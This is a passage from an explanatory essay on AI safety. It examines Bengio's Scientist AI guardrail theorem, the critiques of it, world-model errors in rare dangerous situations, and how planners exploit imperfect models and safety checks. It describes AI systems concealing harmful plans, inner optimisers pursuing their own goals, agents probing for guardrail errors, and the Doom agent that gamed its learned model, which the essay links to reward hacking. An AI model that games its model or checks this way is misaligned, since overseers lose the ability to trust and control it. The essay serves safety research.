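The rule assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which is often true when the output is an answer to a question. It isn't true for the delivery robot on the tram line, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that an agent would need a safe default action instead.

### The theorem about dangerous predictors

Training can't produce the exact posterior, so the predictor is always imperfect. The 2026 theorem bounds the chance that it is dangerous. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of $H$ over its whole deployment by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering.

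Suppose we sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within a band. At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \cdot R.$$

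If $R$ is one in a billion and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This follows because the dangerous fraction of each band is at most $CR$, so the average over all bands is too. The hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical turns each only by misjudging 10,000 messages, all in the direction that lets the harm continue. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, a fraction of $10^{-20000}$ would make them all. The 1% is an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.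 They expect $C$ to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards the dangerous predictors.

### Why accuracy and safety might support each other

The Predictor's training loss is zero only if it answers every question, including questions about harm, with exactly the posterior probability, which is also the honest answer. To conceal a harmful plan, it would have to report probabilities that differ from the posterior on many safety questions, and each difference would add to the loss. Training for accuracy therefore also discourages deception. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes as far as to say that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety".

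With unlimited computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and if the posterior's guardrail keeps total harm below the limit, the Predictor's does too. Before that point, the theorem gives the same upper bound for every stage of training. A predictor with a lower loss could still be more dangerous than one with a higher loss, as long as such cases are rare. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that each improvement in accuracy makes the system safer.

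### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem measures harm by the posterior given the data, not by the truth. If the delivery robot's data contain nothing about children behind parked vans, the posterior may assign a low risk to a route on which the robot hits a child. The predictor would still not be dangerous by the theorem's definition. Bengio and colleagues state that their result does not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard.

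They also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. This exclusion covers most of the accidents in the narrow reading of the claim. The $T\delta$ bound applies to those accidents, but only for a model whose worst-case error is known. The 2026 theorem is about predictors that develop goals of their own.

The result also doesn't cover misuse by people, agents built on top of the Predictor, inputs designed to fool it, or interactions between several Predictors. The designers must also assume or check that many small permitted risks don't add up to a large one. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats the Predictor as one layer of supervision and adds independent checks and operational controls.

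Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee requires training a model from scratch, and that an early, "scrappy" system would probably not meet all its conditions. He still expects such a system to be useful as a guardrail.

### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

The figure of $10^{-20000}$ depends on errors being independent, but a neural network's errors often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in 100 has learned that flattery is harmless. It could then misjudge all 10,000 chatbot messages for the same reason, and the fraction of dangerous predictors would be near 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misunderstanding in line with the harm would be dangerous, and that their estimate of how rare dangerous predictors are can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. They reply that such a misunderstanding would conflict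 with paraphrases, contradictions and other evidence in the data, which would increase the loss. That is plausible for a gross error about flattery, but the argument does not provide a value for $R$.

A network might also contain an inner optimiser, a part that pursues a goal that training never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer that the theorem applies regardless of where the errors come from, because an inner optimiser would still need the same rare pattern of false safety judgements. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

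But accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, so the rarity of dangerous predictors among all networks proves little. The risk depends on the fraction of accurate predictors that are dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed Scientist AI, a commenter described training a network by drawing random weights until the loss is low, and thought nobody would consider this safer than the usual method. $R$ is the chance that this method produces a dangerous predictor, in the worst band. Bengio and colleagues think that chance is tiny, but the commenter evidently saw no reason to trust such a network.

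Experiments could refute the assumption more easily than confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors to about the same loss and search for dangerous ones. If they found many, $R$ would be too large for the theorem to help, but if they found none, the search might have missed them. They could also test whether dangerous predictors can be identified from the quantities that guide training, such as gradients. If so, $C$ could be large.

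### Can training avoid feedback from consequences?

Developers can easily leave a reward for consequences out of the training code, but keeping consequences from influencing the rest of the development process is harder. Under the 2026 design, developers must not let the results of deployment influence which future predictors they select, even if they are selecting for less harm. Suppose a company runs two versions of the Predictor in its delivery robots and keeps the one with fewer collisions. This is ordinary engineering, but the company is choosing a predictor for its effects on the world. It is allowed to add the observed collisions to the dataset for the next training run instead. Bengio and colleagues also admit that the formal version of the requirement is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal version needs more work.

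*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes the opposite complaint, that a system without feedback learns too little. Data can show that two things occur together, but not which causes the other, unless they come from experiments or are combined with assumptions about causes. A guardrail needs to know which is the cause because it has to predict what an action will change. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are available, for example that causes come before their effects. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what followed, and that a scaffold could choose informative experiments and check them for harm. If the data still fit several causal theories, the posterior should spread its probability among them, which makes the guardrail cautious but not necessarily useful.

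The essay also warns that if someone asks the Predictor how to cure cancer, it might describe a plan that includes building a dangerous agent. The guardrail should withhold that answer, provided the posterior assigns a high enough probability to the harm.

Other critics doubt that a predictor can stay separate from agency. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed out that a classifier of chess moves becomes a chess player once someone plays the moves it rates highest. A defender of the proposal replied that agents are a concern because training selects their outputs to bring about certain outcomes, whereas an oracle's outputs depend on something like truth, whatever people do with them. But the defender granted that a scaffold with a feedback loop could still produce dangerous agency. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree.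 They aim to limit a system's goals and its means of acting while increasing its intelligence.

Bengio now wants to build agents from the Predictor too, by using it to estimate which action would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He accepts that an agent trained separately could learn to find questions the guardrail gets wrong, and he calls the completely adversarial case "hopeless". He proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, and training it so that the agent does not exploit cases where the guardrail is uncertain.

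## Errors in rare and dangerous situations

The theorem about Scientist AI does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. A learned world model is most likely to make such mistakes in situations where the agent might violate a constraint, because those situations are rare. The delivery robot's records may include thousands of hours of people walking along pavements but no child running into its path. A new version of the model can then be much more accurate on the records, and on any test drawn from them, without predicting collisions any better.

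### Training data without crashes

Training minimises an average. If situation $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the data and the model's error there is $e_i$, training reduces

$$\sum_i p_i e_i.$$

Suppose the running child appears in one of every 100,000 examples and the model misplaces her by three metres. Removing that error would lower the average error by 0.03 millimetres. Placing everyone else one millimetre more accurately would lower it about 33 times as much. A model that predicts video also averages its error over each image. A pedestrian may fill only a small area of the image, so the road and buildings mostly determine the model's score.

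Driving data also lack crashes, because test drivers brake or swerve in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests models on 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision. The researchers gave each model one image and the path the camera car then drove, had it generate the next frames of video, and checked these by eye for a crash. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a crash in 9% and 12% of the scenes. A new model, trained on ordinary driving and about 6,200 clips of real crashes, did so in 86%.

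The existing models usually avoided the crash by changing the camera car's motion, for instance by stopping it even though the given path continued. In other videos, the gap to the car in front never closed, and in one, a van crossing the road vanished.

Tests on ordinary driving would not have exposed this. On routine clips, the new model's videos were about as realistic as the other models' or more so. It falsely predicted a crash in 8% of uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM, but no model exceeded 1% on a second set of routine clips. Part of its lead may come from having trained on other footage from the same dashcam collection.

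A small test with a real van avoids that problem. In six trials, the researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy across the van's path and used each model to compare driving on with braking, under the same scoring rule. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to the right choice, braking, in all 30 decisions, and Vista did in 9. Before the crossing, Vista always led to the right choice, while the new model led to braking too early three times. So a better model leads to safer choices here, provided that it is better at predicting crashes.

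### Small errors over many steps

Even a model with small errors can be far off by the end of a plan, because it predicts each state from the one it predicted before. Let $\epsilon$ be its largest error in one step, and let $L$ be the most by which one step in the real world can multiply the gap between two nearby states. After $T$ steps, the gap between the predicted and the real state is at most

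$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

If the delivery robot's model errs by one centimetre per step and $L$ is 1, the error is at most 10 centimetres after ten steps and 50 centimetres after fifty. If $L$ is 1.1, it is at most 16 centimetres after ten steps and 11.6 metres after fifty. $L$ can be large on crowded pavements, since a slight shift in the robot's position may decide whether somebody passes it on the left or the right.

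The formula also requires $\epsilon$ to hold in the states the model predicts, as well as in the states it trained on. After a few steps of an unusual plan, the predicted states may be unlike anything in the training data, and then each step adds a larger error than the last.

### What training rewards and what the agent needs

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the wider problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Objective mismatch means that a model is trained to predict recorded data, but the agent needs predictions that lead to good choices. The researchers compared 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Agents tended to earn more reward when their models predicted expert runs more accurately, but accuracy on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relation to reward.

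They also altered a model of the cart, searching for small changes to its last layer that would lower the reward from planning with it but not its accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy improved slightly. This shows that an accurate model can be bad for planning, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) adds that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never act in a way that exposes an inaccurate model's errors.

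The review *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relation between model learning and performance highly nuanced. It also cites a theoretical argument for ordinary training, which is that records of single steps contain, in principle, all the information an agent needs to learn the model and choose its actions. This argument offers little reassurance when the records lack the steps that lead to a crash.

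One remedy is to weight the training data by relevance to the task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best path, which helped when data were scarce. But designers rarely know the best path in advance, and a model trained on data too close to it performed poorly with small deviations. When the agent must follow a constraint, such as avoiding collisions, the remedy could even be harmful. The best path stays away from collisions, so the weighting would remove most of what the model could learn about them.

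Latyshev and colleagues instead train their model to predict rewards, costs and the long-run totals of both, without requiring it to reconstruct the sensor data. This directs the model towards facts that matter for the constraint, but it can learn about a cost only from data in which that cost occurred.

### Learning about danger without causing harm

More data from dangerous situations would help, but collecting it means entering those situations. Latyshev and colleagues write that an agent must encounter potentially unsafe states to learn an accurate model, but would need to know all the hazards beforehand to avoid every violation. The usual compromise is to allow a limited number of violations during training, which they say also limits the safety of the final agent.

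An agent's own experience corrects some errors more readily than others. If the delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that a gap is too narrow, the robot never tries the gap, so it takes a detour and the error lasts indefinitely. If the model wrongly predicts that the gap is safe, the robot drives in, collides, and corrects the model.

The agent can avoid this by learning from others' failures, such as the crashes in the dashcam videos. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses half-trained agents and scripted disturbances to cause failures in a driving simulator, and an expert driving program labels every state along the way with the action it would have taken. The world model learns what follows from a mistake, and the agent learns how to recover. Afterwards the system keeps updating its model from its own driving. In the simulator CARLA, it completed 95% of its routes on average,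 the most of any method compared. Every type of collision became rarer when the system updated its predictors of reward and collision risk along with its model of motion. On real roads, the method would also depend on how well the simulator reproduces crashes.

Some real failures do little harm, so researchers can collect data on them. When Seo and colleagues taught a robot arm to play Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks from a tower, 90 of their 720 recorded attempts ended in failure. Nobody can collect data on delivery robots around children by letting the robots fail.

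### Disagreement as a warning

Even if a model can't be accurate everywhere, the agent could still be cautious where the model is unreliable. To find those places, researchers usually train an ensemble of networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. The networks make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but training doesn't force their predictions to match where data are scarce. Their disagreement $u$ about a state and action therefore estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from randomness in the world.

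Two methods from 2020 used this estimate to make agents pessimistic when they learn from a fixed dataset. MOPO replaces the predicted reward $r$ with $r - \lambda u$, where $u$ is the estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown, and ends a simulated run with a large penalty as soon as it reaches an unknown pair.

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to constraints. Their method, CAP, replaces the predicted cost $c$ with

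$$c + \kappa u.$$

They prove that if the added term is large enough to cover the model's error in every state and action, a policy that stays under its cost limit in the model does so in the real world too. For a world with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, they also show how large $u$ has to be for this to hold with probability at least $1-\eta$, up to a constant factor:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{|S|}{8n}\ln\frac{4|S||A|}{\eta}},$$

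where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state. On a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves and $\eta$ at 5%, the agent would have to try each move about 790,000 times on each square to bring $u$ down to 0.01.

Since a penalty that large can rule out every policy, the practical version of CAP adjusts $\kappa$ during training. It raises $\kappa$ after an episode whose real cost exceeded the limit and lowers it after one that stayed below. On a simulated running robot with a speed limit, fewer than two of 100 training episodes broke the limit. In a car-racing game that allowed no skidding, about 93 of 200 episodes broke the constraint, compared with 101 to 196 for three methods without a world model. With a small fixed $\kappa$, the agent often ended up breaking the constraint, and with a large one it hardly learned the task. The agent could therefore use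 the ensemble's disagreement to identify where to be careful, but it needed real violations to set $\kappa$ high enough.

Later methods refine the uncertainty estimate or replace the penalty with a limit. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* estimates uncertainty with a single pass through one network, and its planner penalises predicted violations and uncertainty separately. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* uses disagreement to guide exploration and to discard unreliable simulated runs.

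*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that requires every predicted state to satisfy the constraint and to lie in a region where the networks' disagreement is small compared with the ordinary randomness of the system. A high reward can therefore no longer make up for high uncertainty. The agent starts with a controller that is safe in a small region, and the permitted region grows as data come in. A simplified version made exploration substantially safer than earlier filters based on neural networks did. The guarantee for the full version assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the networks agree.

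### An experiment in which uncertainty made things worse

In *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wang (2026) tested whether a more accurate model makes a planner better and whether the model's uncertainty is a useful warning of collisions.

A simulated robot had to reach a goal in an arena ten metres square with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It measured distances with lidar, a laser sensor, but could not directly observe how the obstacles moved. A run ended when the robot hit something, reached the goal or ran out of time. At each step the planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest

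$$d_{\text{goal}} + \lambda R,$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the predicted final distance to the goal and $R$ is an optional measure of risk. (The full formula adds a small charge for effort.)

Wang trained four models on the same 200 runs and tested each in another 200:

| World model | Prediction error | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-state model | 0.72 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three physics-based models | 0.90 | 38% |
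| Physics equations plus a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% |
| Fully learned, without physics | 1.47 | 14% |

The three single models earned statistically equivalent rewards, although the largest prediction error was twice the smallest. The ensemble did much worse than all three, even though it predicted more accurately than two of them. Wang also increased the fully learned model's training data from 25 to 400 runs. Its prediction error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but its collision rate fell only from 16% to 14%.

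These results are weaker evidence than they appear against the claim that a better model makes the agent safer, because the planner was not really checking a constraint. Its formula has no term for obstacles unless $R$ is switched on, and Wang introduces $R$ only for the second experiment. Without that term, the planner heads straight for the goal, so predicting collisions more accurately does not help it avoid them. Wang did find the same pattern with controllers trained with a reward that penalized collisions, which partly answers this objection.

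The equivalence test was also loose. It treated rewards less than one unit apart as equivalent, and a run that ends in a collision earns ten units less than one that reaches the goal. Two models could therefore pass even if one caused collisions in nearly ten percentage points more of its runs.

Wang's explanation is that a planner only needs to rank plans correctly. If a hidden fact, such as an obstacle's speed, shifts the predicted cost of every plan by about the same amount, the best plan still ranks first. Correct ranking is enough for pursuing a goal, but not for meeting a constraint with a fixed limit. If the delivery robot's model places a pedestrian one metre too far away under every plan, it still ranks the plans correctly by distance from her, but the robot can accept plans that bring it closer to her than the limit allows.

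In the second experiment, Wang kept the model and the planner the same and compared four measures of risk. These were the model's uncertainty along the planned path, the smallest distance from the path to an obstacle, the time until the robot would come too close to an obstacle, and the output of a small network trained on past collisions.

| Measure of risk | Collisions without it | With $\lambda = 1$ | With $\lambda = 5$ |
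|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Network trained on past collisions | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

The uncertainty penalty failed because uncertainty about the next state was a poor measure of risk at the constraint boundary. The model's uncertainty was high in open areas with little data, where a wrong prediction did no harm. It was fairly low near moving obstacles, because they move predictably once the robot has seen them. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06. The penalty therefore steered the robot out of open space and into narrow passages that were easy to predict but dangerous.

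Wang recommends that designers check any proposed warning signal against recorded outcomes before using it. One test is to compare pairs of states, one that led to a collision and one that did not, and count how often the signal is higher for the state that led to a collision. Guessing would score 50%. Uncertainty scored 60%, the network trained on collisions 97%, and the distance measure 100%.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. Collisions rose from 52 in 200 runs (26%) to 68 in 200 (34%). If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting positions for both sets, so a paired test might be more decisive, but the paper reports one only for the comparison between uncertainty and the collision network, where the difference is clear. The paper also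 doesn't identify the model that produced the 26% baseline, and none of the four models had that rate in the first experiment.

The distance measure checks the robot's predicted path against the obstacles' current positions, which is close to writing the constraint into the planner, so its success is not very surprising. The drop in collisions from 26% to 1% is therefore evidence for consequence-checking agents, but Wang did not test whether a more accurate model would reduce collisions further once this check was in place. The network that predicts collisions has to be trained on past ones, so some must happen before it can help. Wang describes its only inputs as the robot's own state and action, so it is unclear how it could predict collisions so well when the obstacles are in new places in every run.

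Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the agent can't observe everything and a small change of course can turn a safe path into a collision. In smoother, fully observed tasks, accuracy does correlate with planning performance, and uncertainty penalties work better.

### When uncertainty does help

A model's uncertainty is a good warning when the dangerous states are also unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car, using training data from 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden zone. Their filter recognised unsafe states from the model's uncertainty alone, with 94% accuracy when safe and unsafe states were weighted equally. The obstacles that Wang's robot needed to avoid, by contrast, were familiar.

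Most tasks have both familiar and unfamiliar dangers. In Seo and colleagues' block task, adding the ensemble's disagreement to a classifier trained on failures cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%. A version trained only on successful runs, which could detect failures only as unfamiliar situations, had a failure rate of 28%. Uncertainty therefore improved a filter that had learned from failures, but was a poor substitute for that training.

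An uncertainty measure that counted ordinary randomness as well as lack of knowledge reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but raised the share of unfinished attempts from 8% to 28%.

All these methods rely on disagreement being high when the prediction is wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, found that it can instead be low in the latent-state models used by Dreamer and many safety filters. They had such models predict 50 steps ahead on four simulated control tasks, then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the results. When a run started in an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the prediction error kept growing. The predicted states had drifted back towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree. The models also overestimated rewards, probably because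 most of those regions were ones reached through successful behaviour.

Seo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the model predicts that a car will drive into a zone missing from the data and then jump to a safe place. Their filter can still catch this, because it rejects a plan if disagreement is high at any step. But when Berger and colleagues started from familiar states, disagreement stayed low as the error built up, so a filter based on disagreement would have missed it. Cao and Bansal's filter, which compares predictions with what the cameras then show, can detect such errors, but only after the robot has begun to act on them.

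## How planning finds the model's mistakes

A planner compares many plans and picks the one with the best predicted result. That plan may be good, or the model may have overestimated its result. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to find one whose result the model badly overestimates. Rare errors in the model therefore matter more than they would if the agent came across them only by chance.

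Suppose the delivery robot compares routes by their predicted times. The real times have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and so do the model's errors, which average zero and are unrelated to the real times. If both follow a bell curve, the best-looking of ten routes appears 22 seconds faster than the average route but is really only 11 seconds faster. The best-looking of 1,000 appears 46 seconds faster but is really 23 seconds faster. The wider search finds a faster route, but the chosen route's predicted time is now 23 seconds too short instead of 11. With a better model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the predicted time for the best-looking of 1,000 routes is only about 7 seconds too short.

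Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that the option with the highest estimate is on average worth less than that estimate, even if the estimates have no bias. In their example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option that looks best then appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

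When the estimate is of a cost that the agent has to keep low, the same effect makes it too low. If $\hat c(a)$ is an unbiased estimate of the true cost $c(a)$ of action $a$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \hat c(a)\big] \le \min_a c(a).$$

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the costs estimated by two standard methods with the real costs, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The estimates were consistently too low in several simulated environments. Actions that earned a high reward but broke the constraint therefore looked safe, and the agents chose them. These methods learn to estimate costs directly, without a world model, but choosing the lowest of many noisy estimates also leads to underestimation when the estimates come from a world model.

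In the bell-curve example, a wider search always finds a better route on average, but this is no longer true if the model's largest errors exceed any real difference between plans. Suppose no route is really more than a minute faster than average, but on one route in 10,000 the model predicts that the robot can drive through a hedge, so it underestimates the travel time by five minutes. A planner that searches ten routes will almost certainly miss that error, but one that searches 100,000 will almost certainly find it. Past a certain point, more search makes the chosen plan worse.

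### How unsafe plans get past the check

Suppose the agent's safety check misses each unsafe plan with probability $q$, independently of the others. If the planner proposes $n$ unsafe plans, the probability that at least one of them passes is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

| Chance of missing an unsafe plan | Unsafe plans proposed | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 39.4% |
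| 0.1% | 5,000 | 99.3% |

Reducing the share of unsafe plans that the world model misses to a tenth does not make the agent safer if the planner also proposes ten times as many unsafe plans.

An unsafe plan that passes does harm only if the robot carries it out, and the robot carries out the fastest plan that passes. The risk therefore depends on $m$, the number of unsafe plans that look faster than the best safe plan. The probability that the robot chooses an unsafe plan is $1-(1-q)^m$. With $q$ at 1%, this is 9.6% if ten of the 500 unsafe plans look faster, and 99.3% if all of them do. Designers usually impose a constraint because breaking it would help with the task, so $m$ may well be large. On a crowded pavement, for example, most of the fastest routes go too close to somebody.

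Real errors are correlated across plans. If the model fails to predict the child behind the parked vans, it is wrong about every plan that goes past them. In the extreme case, the check misses either all 500 unsafe plans or none, and the chance of a miss stays at 1% however many plans the planner proposes. But most planners refine their best plans instead of generating each one from scratch, so once a planner finds a plan that the model overrates, it proposes variations on that plan. The robot also replans several times a second, and each new scene is another chance for the model to be wrong.

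The check is least reliable when safe plans are scarce. Let $\alpha$ be the share of proposed plans that are safe, and suppose that all of these pass. Then the probability that a plan is unsafe, given that it passed, is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,q}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,q}.$$

If $q$, the chance that the model passes an unsafe plan, is 1%, then the chance that a passing plan is unsafe is 1% when half of the plans are safe, 50% when one in 100 is, and 91% when one in 1,000 is. So if a robot in a dense crowd has rejected hundreds of plans, there is good reason to distrust the one that passes.

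Experiments with language models show this pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models attempt mathematics problems until an answer passed an automatic check, then asked human experts to re-examine some of the passing answers. The experts rejected 28% of these answers when the problem had taken two attempts, 35% when it had taken three or four, and 49% when it had taken five to eight.

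In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that models rewrote until they passed a set of tests. If a faulty program that passes does harm, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computing was free, and could be zero for weak models. Stronger models wrote fewer faulty programs that passed, which suggests that a robot would also benefit from a planner that proposes fewer unsafe plans.

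### An agent that won inside its own model

In the best-known early example, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room and the player has to survive as long as possible. They recorded 10,000 rounds of random play, trained a world model on them, and then trained the agent entirely inside that model.

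In early runs, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the model's monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent also had access to the model's hidden state, which made such tricks easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare the agent to a player who can see the game engine's memory.

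A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. At a temperature of 1, the model draws outcomes with the probabilities it has learned. Lower values favour the most likely outcome, and higher values add randomness. A round lasts at most 2,100 steps.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
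| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent scored nearly perfectly in that model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which survived for 210 steps. It did best in the real game after training in a model somewhat more random than the one the researchers had fitted to the data. The extra randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit and the simulated game more dangerous than the real one. This somewhat supports Dalrymple and colleagues' preference for models that overestimate what could go wrong.

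### Why some misranking is unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks when a designer can rule out such failures. It defines exploitation by how two models rank policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ in a world that follows model $\mathcal T$. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, for some $\gamma$ below 1. The real dynamics $\mathcal T$ and the agent's model $\mathcal T'$ are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

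$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

For example, the model may predict that it is better for the delivery robot to squeeze past the pushchair than to wait behind it, when waiting is actually better. By this definition, an inaccurate model can still be harmless. If it underestimates every policy but ranks them correctly, an agent that trusts it still chooses the best one.

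The main theorem is that exploitation is unavoidable on any rich set of policies, meaning one that includes all small variations on at least one policy. A small variation might raise the probability of overtaking in some state from 30% to 31%. The only exceptions are when the two models rank all the policies identically or when one model rates them all as equally good.

The reason is easier to see if the policies are points on a map and the reward a model predicts for each policy is the height of the ground there. The two models then give two landscapes over the same map. If their directions of steepest ascent differ at some point, some step from that point goes uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, so the models rank the policies at its two ends in opposite orders. Opposite rankings are ruled out only if the uphill directions agree everywhere in the region, and the paper proves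 that the models then rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that the average reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere.

Restricting the agent to good policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all near-optimal policies, which still includes small variations. The same is true of the set of all nearly deterministic policies. The argument also covers reward hacking, where the error is not in the world model but in the measure of success, such as a badly written constraint.

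The theorem guarantees only that a misranked pair exists. The difference between the two policies may be negligible, and the planner may never compare them. The theorem doesn't cover a planner that chooses from a fixed list of 500 plans, because a finite list doesn't include all small variations. Such a list may still contain misranked pairs, and the paper leaves open what conditions would rule them out. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions and an agent that can observe the full state, assumptions that don't hold for a robot on a street.

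### The safe horizon

The paper also defines a graded version to exclude trivial cases. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the two policies' values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ under each model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and $\delta$ is again the model's worst-case error in total variation distance. The effective horizon, $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter.

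The proof starts from a known limit on how far the two models can disagree about a single policy:

$$|J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)| \le h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If the models rank two policies in opposite orders, each by more than $\varepsilon$, they must disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ about at least one of the two. This can't happen if the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon$. Solving for $h$ gives the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which the guarantee holds:

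$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

If the designers tolerate a loss of one step's full reward, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps, and with $\delta = 0.0001$ it is 101. Each of the delivery robot's steps lasts half a second, so these horizons are 5.5 seconds and about 50 seconds. With a hundredth of the model error, the robot can plan only about nine times as far ahead. The horizon grows so slowly because a longer plan has more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each early error can also lose more reward later on.

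### From rewards to constraints

These results are about ranking policies by reward, but the robot's safety check compares a predicted risk with a fixed threshold. We can connect the two with a reward that depends only on violations: the robot earns 1 for every step before its first collision and nothing afterwards. A policy then earns less the sooner and the more often its runs end in a collision. On a rich set of policies, unless the model ranks all of them correctly by this measure, it will rate some policy as safer than one that is actually less dangerous. If the threshold lies between their predicted scores, the check allows the more dangerous policy and rejects the safer one.

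In the worst case in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the agent has one harmless action and one that ends the run with probability $\delta$ at each step, and the model has the two swapped. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the effective horizon is 11 steps, always taking the harmless action is worth 11 and always taking the other is worth 10, so an agent that trusts the model loses 1.

A loss that is acceptable in reward can be far too large in risk. Under the $T\delta$ bound, an 11-step plan can have a real risk 11 percentage points above its predicted risk if $\delta$ is 0.01. If $\delta$ is 0.0001, a 101-step plan can still exceed its predicted risk by about one percentage point. Both gaps are much too large for a robot with a risk threshold of one in a million. For a constraint, the $T\delta$ bound is more useful than the exploitability theorem because it limits the risk itself. The theorem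 shows why designers can't expect an imperfect model to be free of such errors, however good it is on average.

### Longer searches that end in worse plans

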